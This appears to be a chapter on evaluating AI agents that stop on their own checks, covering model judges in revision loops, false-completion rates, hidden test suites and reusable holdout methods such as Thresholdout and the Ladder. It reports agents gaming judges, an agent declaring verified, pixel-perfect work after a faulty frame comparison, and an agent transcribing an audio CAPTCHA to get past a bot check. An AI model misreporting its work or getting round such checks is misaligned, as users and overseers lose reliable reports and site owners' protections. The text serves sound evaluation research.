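A judge's error rate measured on finished work applies to a single verdict. In a loop, each round gives the judge another chance to pass a wrong draft. Suppose a judge passes 8% of wrong drafts and its errors are independent. An agent that never submits a correct draft then has a 22% chance of passing within three rounds, the default limit in Anthropic's rubric loop, and an 81% chance within 20 rounds, the maximum.

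The judge's comments can improve the work, as they did with the charging brief, but they also reveal what the judge looks for. An agent told that its report "lacks evidence" might find a better source, or it might add a quotation that looks like evidence but doesn't support the claim. After several rounds, the drafts may no longer resemble the work used to measure the judge's error rate.

To find out which effect is larger, researchers could have experts rate every draft without knowing which round it came from or how the judge scored it. If the judge's scores kept rising after the experts' ratings levelled off, the agent would be improving more at satisfying the judge than at doing the task. There is little direct evidence of this kind, and none of the studies of judges described above tracked both scores through successive revisions.

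Related evidence comes from choosing the highest-scoring of many answers, which also optimizes against a judge but involves no comments. Iyengar tested this with a score that combines several judges and scoring models. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when ordinary judges picked the answer. On GPQA, it was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when a single judge's verdict was used. As the number of candidates grows, success depends more on how many of the very highest-scoring answers are correct, so a score that works well on average can still select wrong answers.

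Training puts much stronger pressure on a judge. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a model that learned to write little more than the opening phrases of an argument because its judge rewarded them.

Using a judge to select work doesn't always make results worse. OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to check its work carefully, let it download files, and had a GPT-5 judge choose the best of four attempts. Human experts then preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute that gain to the prompt, so it is weak evidence of what the judge contributed.

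## Evaluating agents that stop on their own checks

An agent that stops when its tests pass, or when a model judge approves its draft, has shown that it can satisfy a check. Anyone planning to give it work without a check needs to know whether it can tell when the work is done. A single score can easily conflate these two abilities.

On the login task, an agent that receives the four tests only has to change the code until all four pass. An agent that receives just the written requirement, that customers can log in and nobody else can, must think of null and wrong passwords itself, test them and decide when it has tested enough. The evaluator can grade both agents with the same held-out tests, but only the second agent's score depends on its judgement about what to check.

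In Ma and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 passed every test when it could run them, but at most 85% when it couldn't. Teams that always supply a good test suite should evaluate agents with the suite available, while teams that delegate work in a sentence or two should withhold it. Running the same tasks with and without the suite, using the same held-out grader, measures how much the agent relies on it.

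### Counting completions and mistakes

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each, without access to the grader. For each task, the evaluator records whether the agent declared it done and whether the final work was correct.

| | Work correct | Work wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent declared it done | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Agent didn't declare it done | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

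The success rate is 65% if only the final work counts, and 60% if the agent also has to recognize that it has finished. The false-completion rate is the share of declared completions that are wrong, which is 20 of 80, or 25%. Users can use this rate to judge how much to trust an agent that says it is done. The five missed completions make up about 8% of the correct results. In those runs, the agent may have wasted money on further work and could have broken something that was already right.

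The false completion rate depends on the denominator. The same 20 false completions are 57% of the 35 failures. The AppWorld figure for false success is also a share of failures.

An evaluation also needs both error rates, because an agent can lower either one by changing how readily it declares success. If this agent declared every task done, it would have no missed completions, but its false-completion rate would rise to 35%. If it never declared a task done, it would have no false completions but would miss all 65 correct results.

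Now suppose the agent declares a task done whenever its own check passes, and the evaluator grades with that same check. The evaluator reports a success rate of 80% and a false-completion rate of zero, but has counted 20 wrong results as successes and five correct ones as failures. A better agent or a larger sample would not reveal these errors, because the same check determines both whether the agent declares a task done and whether the evaluator counts it as a success.

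### Agents that write their own acceptance tests

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents without showing them the acceptance criterion, so each agent had to invent its own. They ran five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, in four harnesses on three benchmarks. They also tested Codex and Claude Code with their makers' own models.

The researchers read every failure of the model Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The agent passed 18 tasks and failed 45. It ended 35 of the failed runs with a final report, and in each one it stated that it had verified every requirement. The false-completion rate was therefore at least 66% (35 of 53), even if all 18 successful runs ended with a similar report.

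In three of these runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy but explained it away, for instance as a defect in its own test program. Each time, the grader failed the work because of that discrepancy.

One task was to design a chip for an 8-bit games console. The chip's video output had to match a reference image pixel by pixel. The agent didn't have the image, so it wrote its own model of the console to compare against. Its early repairs were real and cut the mismatch more than a hundredfold. It then compared frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of its model's output, measured a mismatch of zero and reported a pixel-perfect result. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

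openJiuwen prompts the agent to re-check all requirements before it finishes, but this didn't help on the console task, where the agent repeated the same faulty comparison for seven more turns. The reminder appeared in 54 of the 63 tasks but didn't determine the outcome in any of the matched runs that Li and colleagues examined.

They conclude that checking can't substitute for supplying the criterion. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because it had no condition in which agents received the criterion. Kimi K3 also passed the console task in another harness without seeing the criterion, by removing the last defect instead of changing the comparison. Each pairing had only one counted run per task, so the difference between harnesses could be due to chance. The evidence that this agent's reports were unreliable is much stronger, because 35 of them were false.

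Sometimes an agent is right not to finish. On one web task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out, and asked the user to solve it. Two harnesses ended their runs there, and both runs scored 0. Another harness, openJiuwen, twice sent its standard message to continue working, after which the model transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, completed the task and scored 1. Many website owners and users would prefer the runs that scored 0. An evaluator should count such handovers to the user separately from runs in which the agent got stuck.

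### Why the agent thought it had finished

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several causes of false completions in about 6,000 runs on hard tasks. The runs used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in two harnesses.

| Label | What happened before the agent declared success | Example from the login task |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified claim | It ran no substantive check, although one was available | It edits the function and stops without running a test |
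| False success claim | It passed a check of its own making | It tries one empty password and sees a refusal |
| Hidden-test regression | It passed tests supplied with the task, then failed the hidden ones | All four visible tests pass, but a second customer can't log in |

A harness can prevent many unverified claims by requiring the agent to run a test before it finishes. This requirement won't prevent a false success claim, in which the agent ran a test but chose a poor one. In a hidden-test regression, the agent passed the visible tests, so the task's author may need to improve them.

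Hidden-test regressions occurred in 4.9% to 10.0% of runs, depending on the model and harness. GPT-5.4 had more of them in its maker's harness than in a general-purpose one, and Claude Opus 4.6 had fewer.

The other two causes have no reliable figures of their own. Human annotators agreed reasonably well about both on a sample of nearly 200 failed runs, but the model judge that labelled the full set didn't reproduce their verdicts. It found only about a tenth as many unverified claims as the annotators did. Shi and colleagues therefore combined these two labels with four others in a group that covers 16.7% to 24.3% of runs. They tuned the judge's instructions on the same sample they used to measure its accuracy, so it may be less accurate on new runs than reported.

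### Visible tests to build with, hidden tests to grade with

Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, separates stopping from grading while building an agent. The agent being built, such as one for customer service, is defined by a prompt and a set of tool descriptions. One coding agent turns a written specification into tests. A second edits the prompt until every visible test passes or it has used six rounds.

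Between 30% and 60% of the tests are hidden in storage that the second agent can't access. The hidden tests use reworded customer requests and boundary cases, such as an order worth exactly the refund limit. They also check that the response changes when a relevant condition does.

Rehan wrote four specifications, each with a first version and a revised version that added tools or changed policies. Rehan ran each version three times, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role.

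| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed every visible test | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Visible tests passed in those runs | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden tests passed in those runs, on average | 97.3% | 77.7% |

The successful runs on both versions would have scored 100% if the visible tests had also been the grader. The hidden tests show a gap of about 22 percentage points for the revised versions, the kind of gap SpecBench measures. In the worst run, the finished prompt passed only 51.1% of the hidden tests. The averages exclude runs that never met the stopping condition, which was passing all the visible tests.

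Rehan also checked the visible tests by planting faults in finished prompts, such as a skipped identity check. For the revised versions, the visible tests caught every planted fault that changed the agent's behaviour, yet the prompts without planted faults still failed more than a fifth of the hidden tests. A suite can therefore catch all the planted faults and still miss others. The hidden tests may also miss faults, because the same model wrote both sets from the same specification and could have misread it both times.

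Rehan describes a mode for agents in production in which failing hidden tests become visible and the second agent rebuilds the prompt. This is a sensible way to repair an agent, but the revealed tests can no longer measure how it handles cases it wasn't built to pass.

### How held-out tests wear out

Held-out tests can lose their value even if no agent sees them. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a prompt, scores each on 100 held-out tasks and keeps the best. If every version really succeeds 60% of the time and their scores vary independently, the winner will score about 69% on average. The score is too high because the developer used it to choose the prompt. Choosing a harness or a model by held-out score has the same effect.

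An evaluator can allow for this if the developer fixes all the versions in advance. For k versions and n independent tasks, the chance that any measured success rate is off by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

To be 95% sure that one version's score is within 5 percentage points of the truth, the evaluator needs about 740 tasks. To be 95% sure that the scores of 100 versions are all that accurate, the evaluator needs about 1,660 tasks, little more than twice as many.

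This calculation is not valid when the developer uses one score to design the next version. Hardt (2017) explains in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that the new version then depends on the held-out data, while the formula assumes it is independent. He adds that deciding adaptively when to stop early can be an instance of the same problem.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the effect on purely random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels better than a coin flip. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them. The resulting classifier correctly labeled more than 63% of the held-out examples, although its true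 accuracy was 50%.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets people consult held-out data many times while limiting what they learn from it. For an agent, the training set would be a collection of development tasks that the developer can inspect freely. Each time the developer submits a version, the algorithm does the following:

1. It compares the version's average score on the development tasks with its average on the held-out tasks.
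2. If the difference is below a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, it returns the development score. The developer learns only that the two scores are close.
3. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold so that a developer can't work out the held-out score from whether a version falls above or below the threshold.

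Let m be the number of versions submitted, B the budget, τ the largest acceptable error and β the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true average as long as fewer than B versions have overfitted the development tasks. The number of held-out tasks this requires is, up to a constant factor,

(ln(m/β) / τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

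The number of versions appears only inside a logarithm, so a developer can submit very many of them. The number of overfitted versions matters much more, because each one reveals something about the held-out tasks.

In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery, though Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings than their proof requires. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related mechanism that returns only a yes or no for each hypothesis.

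Limiting the answers works because it limits which versions the developer could submit next. After b yes-or-no answers there are at most 2^b possible histories, so a developer following a fixed procedure could submit at most 2^b different versions next. The chance that the next score is misleading is therefore at most 2^b times what it would have been without the answers. Fewer or less varied answers keep that factor small.

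### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied this idea to machine-learning competitions, where teams submit repeatedly and a leaderboard shows their best results. The Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by more than a set step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise, it repeats the old score.

Suppose the step is 1 percentage point and an agent's best published failure rate is 40%. A new version that fails 39.4% of the held-out tasks has improved by less than the step, so the leaderboard still shows 40%. The next version fails 38.2%, and the leaderboard shows 38%. The developer can't exploit tiny changes in the score because the Ladder never reports them.

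For k submissions and n held-out examples, the published best is, with high probability, within an error of order

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the true best, even if the team designs each submission in response to earlier scores. By contrast, Blum and Hardt found that the error of the mechanism then used by Kaggle, a competition platform, could grow with the square root of k. In a test on real Kaggle submissions where little overfitting had occurred, the Ladder's ranking didn't differ significantly from Kaggle's.

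The guarantee is weak at the size of most agent benchmarks. For 20 submissions to a 500-task benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that the best published score is within about 39 percentage points of its true value. Actual errors should usually be far smaller, but the proof doesn't ensure this. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, halving the guaranteed error takes eight times as many tasks.

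Hardt later constructed a practical attack that badly biased the original Ladder. A version with random noise resisted the attack and improved the exponent in the guarantee from 1/3 to 2/5. A participant with several accounts can also get around the one-best-score-per-team rule. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts the participant holds. Teams that share their held-out scores would cause a similar problem.

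Thresholdout and the Ladder both assume that the held-out tasks are drawn independently at random from the work the evaluator cares about, that scores lie within a fixed range, and that developers learn about the held-out answers only through the mechanism. Agent benchmarks often break the first and third assumptions. For example, SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 projects, and models may have seen some of the solutions in training.

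Neither method can repair a bad grader, because both only make the estimate of its pass rate more reliable.

A simpler protection is to keep a second held-out set and use it once, after all choices are final. Kaggle already did this by ranking teams on a private part of the test data when a competition ended. For a team with a few hundred tasks, a second set is probably more useful than a mechanism whose guarantee needs many thousands of tasks.

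### Is it fair to withhold the tests?

Some hidden tests reward guessing. In one task that Shi and colleagues reviewed, 14 runs from five combinations of model and harness all failed the same 53 of 54 tests, because the test file imported the code under a name and location that were not in the instructions. Another grader accepted "0.304" but rejected "30.4 percentage points". The reviewers found that about a third of the hardest candidate tasks from more than 30 benchmarks were broken.

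Held-out tests, like any other grader, should check only what the task states or what its environment clearly implies. Shi and colleagues apply this rule to every assertion in a test and also require a test for every stated requirement. Rehan instructs the agent that writes the tests to leave out any expectation it can't support by citing a clause of the specification. If the login task says to refuse wrong passwords, a test can use any wrong password without disclosing it to the agent beforehand.

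An agent also needs to know the pass mark to decide when to stop. Some tasks in Harbor-Index, the set of 82 difficult tasks that Shi and colleagues selected, require a faster program, and a run passes only if it beats the best earlier result. An agent that doesn't know this mark could make a real improvement, reasonably consider the work finished and fail.

Users often want things they don't state, and a grader that checks only stated requirements won't measure whether an agent anticipates them. An evaluator who wants to measure this can tell the agent to expect unstated needs and have people judge the result.

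### What to disclose

A reader can't interpret a success rate without knowing who saw which check, including the people and programs that chose the prompt, harness and model. An evaluation report should state how many versions of the agent were scored on the held-out tasks and whether those scores influenced later versions.

An evaluation report should also give the number of attempts per task, the number of submissions within each attempt, and the rule for choosing which result counts. Reruns need a rule too, because without one an evaluator could keep rerunning failures until they passed. Shi and colleagues rerun a task after an infrastructure fault, such as a provider outage, but not after the agent runs out of time.

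Evaluators should separately count runs that end because the agent reached its budget limit. In 453 of the 1,476 runs on Harbor-Index, or 31%, the agent ran out of time without giving an answer. The time limit was typically 1.2 times what the fastest frontier model had needed, so the benchmark measures speed as well as ability. Harness faults can also make an agent look slow. Li and colleagues found 34 runs in which a harness with no default time limit on commands waited for a command that never returned. Where possible, evaluators should also grade the work that existed at the cutoff, as Yang and colleagues did with unfinished patches.

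Finally, the report should describe the runs that people reviewed and how the evaluator selected them. The sample has to include passes, and its size limits what it can show. If reviewers read 30 randomly chosen passes and find nothing wrong, the share of false passes could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

For the 100 runs in the first table, a disclosure could read:

The agent had the written requirements but no tests. The developers compared six prompts on separate tasks and used the held-out tests once, on the final version. The agent made one attempt at each of 100 tasks, with a limit of 50 turns. It declared 80 tasks done but got 20 of them wrong. Of the other 20 runs, 12 reached the turn limit, 6 ended with a question to the user and 2 crashed. The final work was correct in 5 of these 20 runs. Two engineers read 30 randomly chosen passes and all 35 failures, and agreed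 with every verdict.
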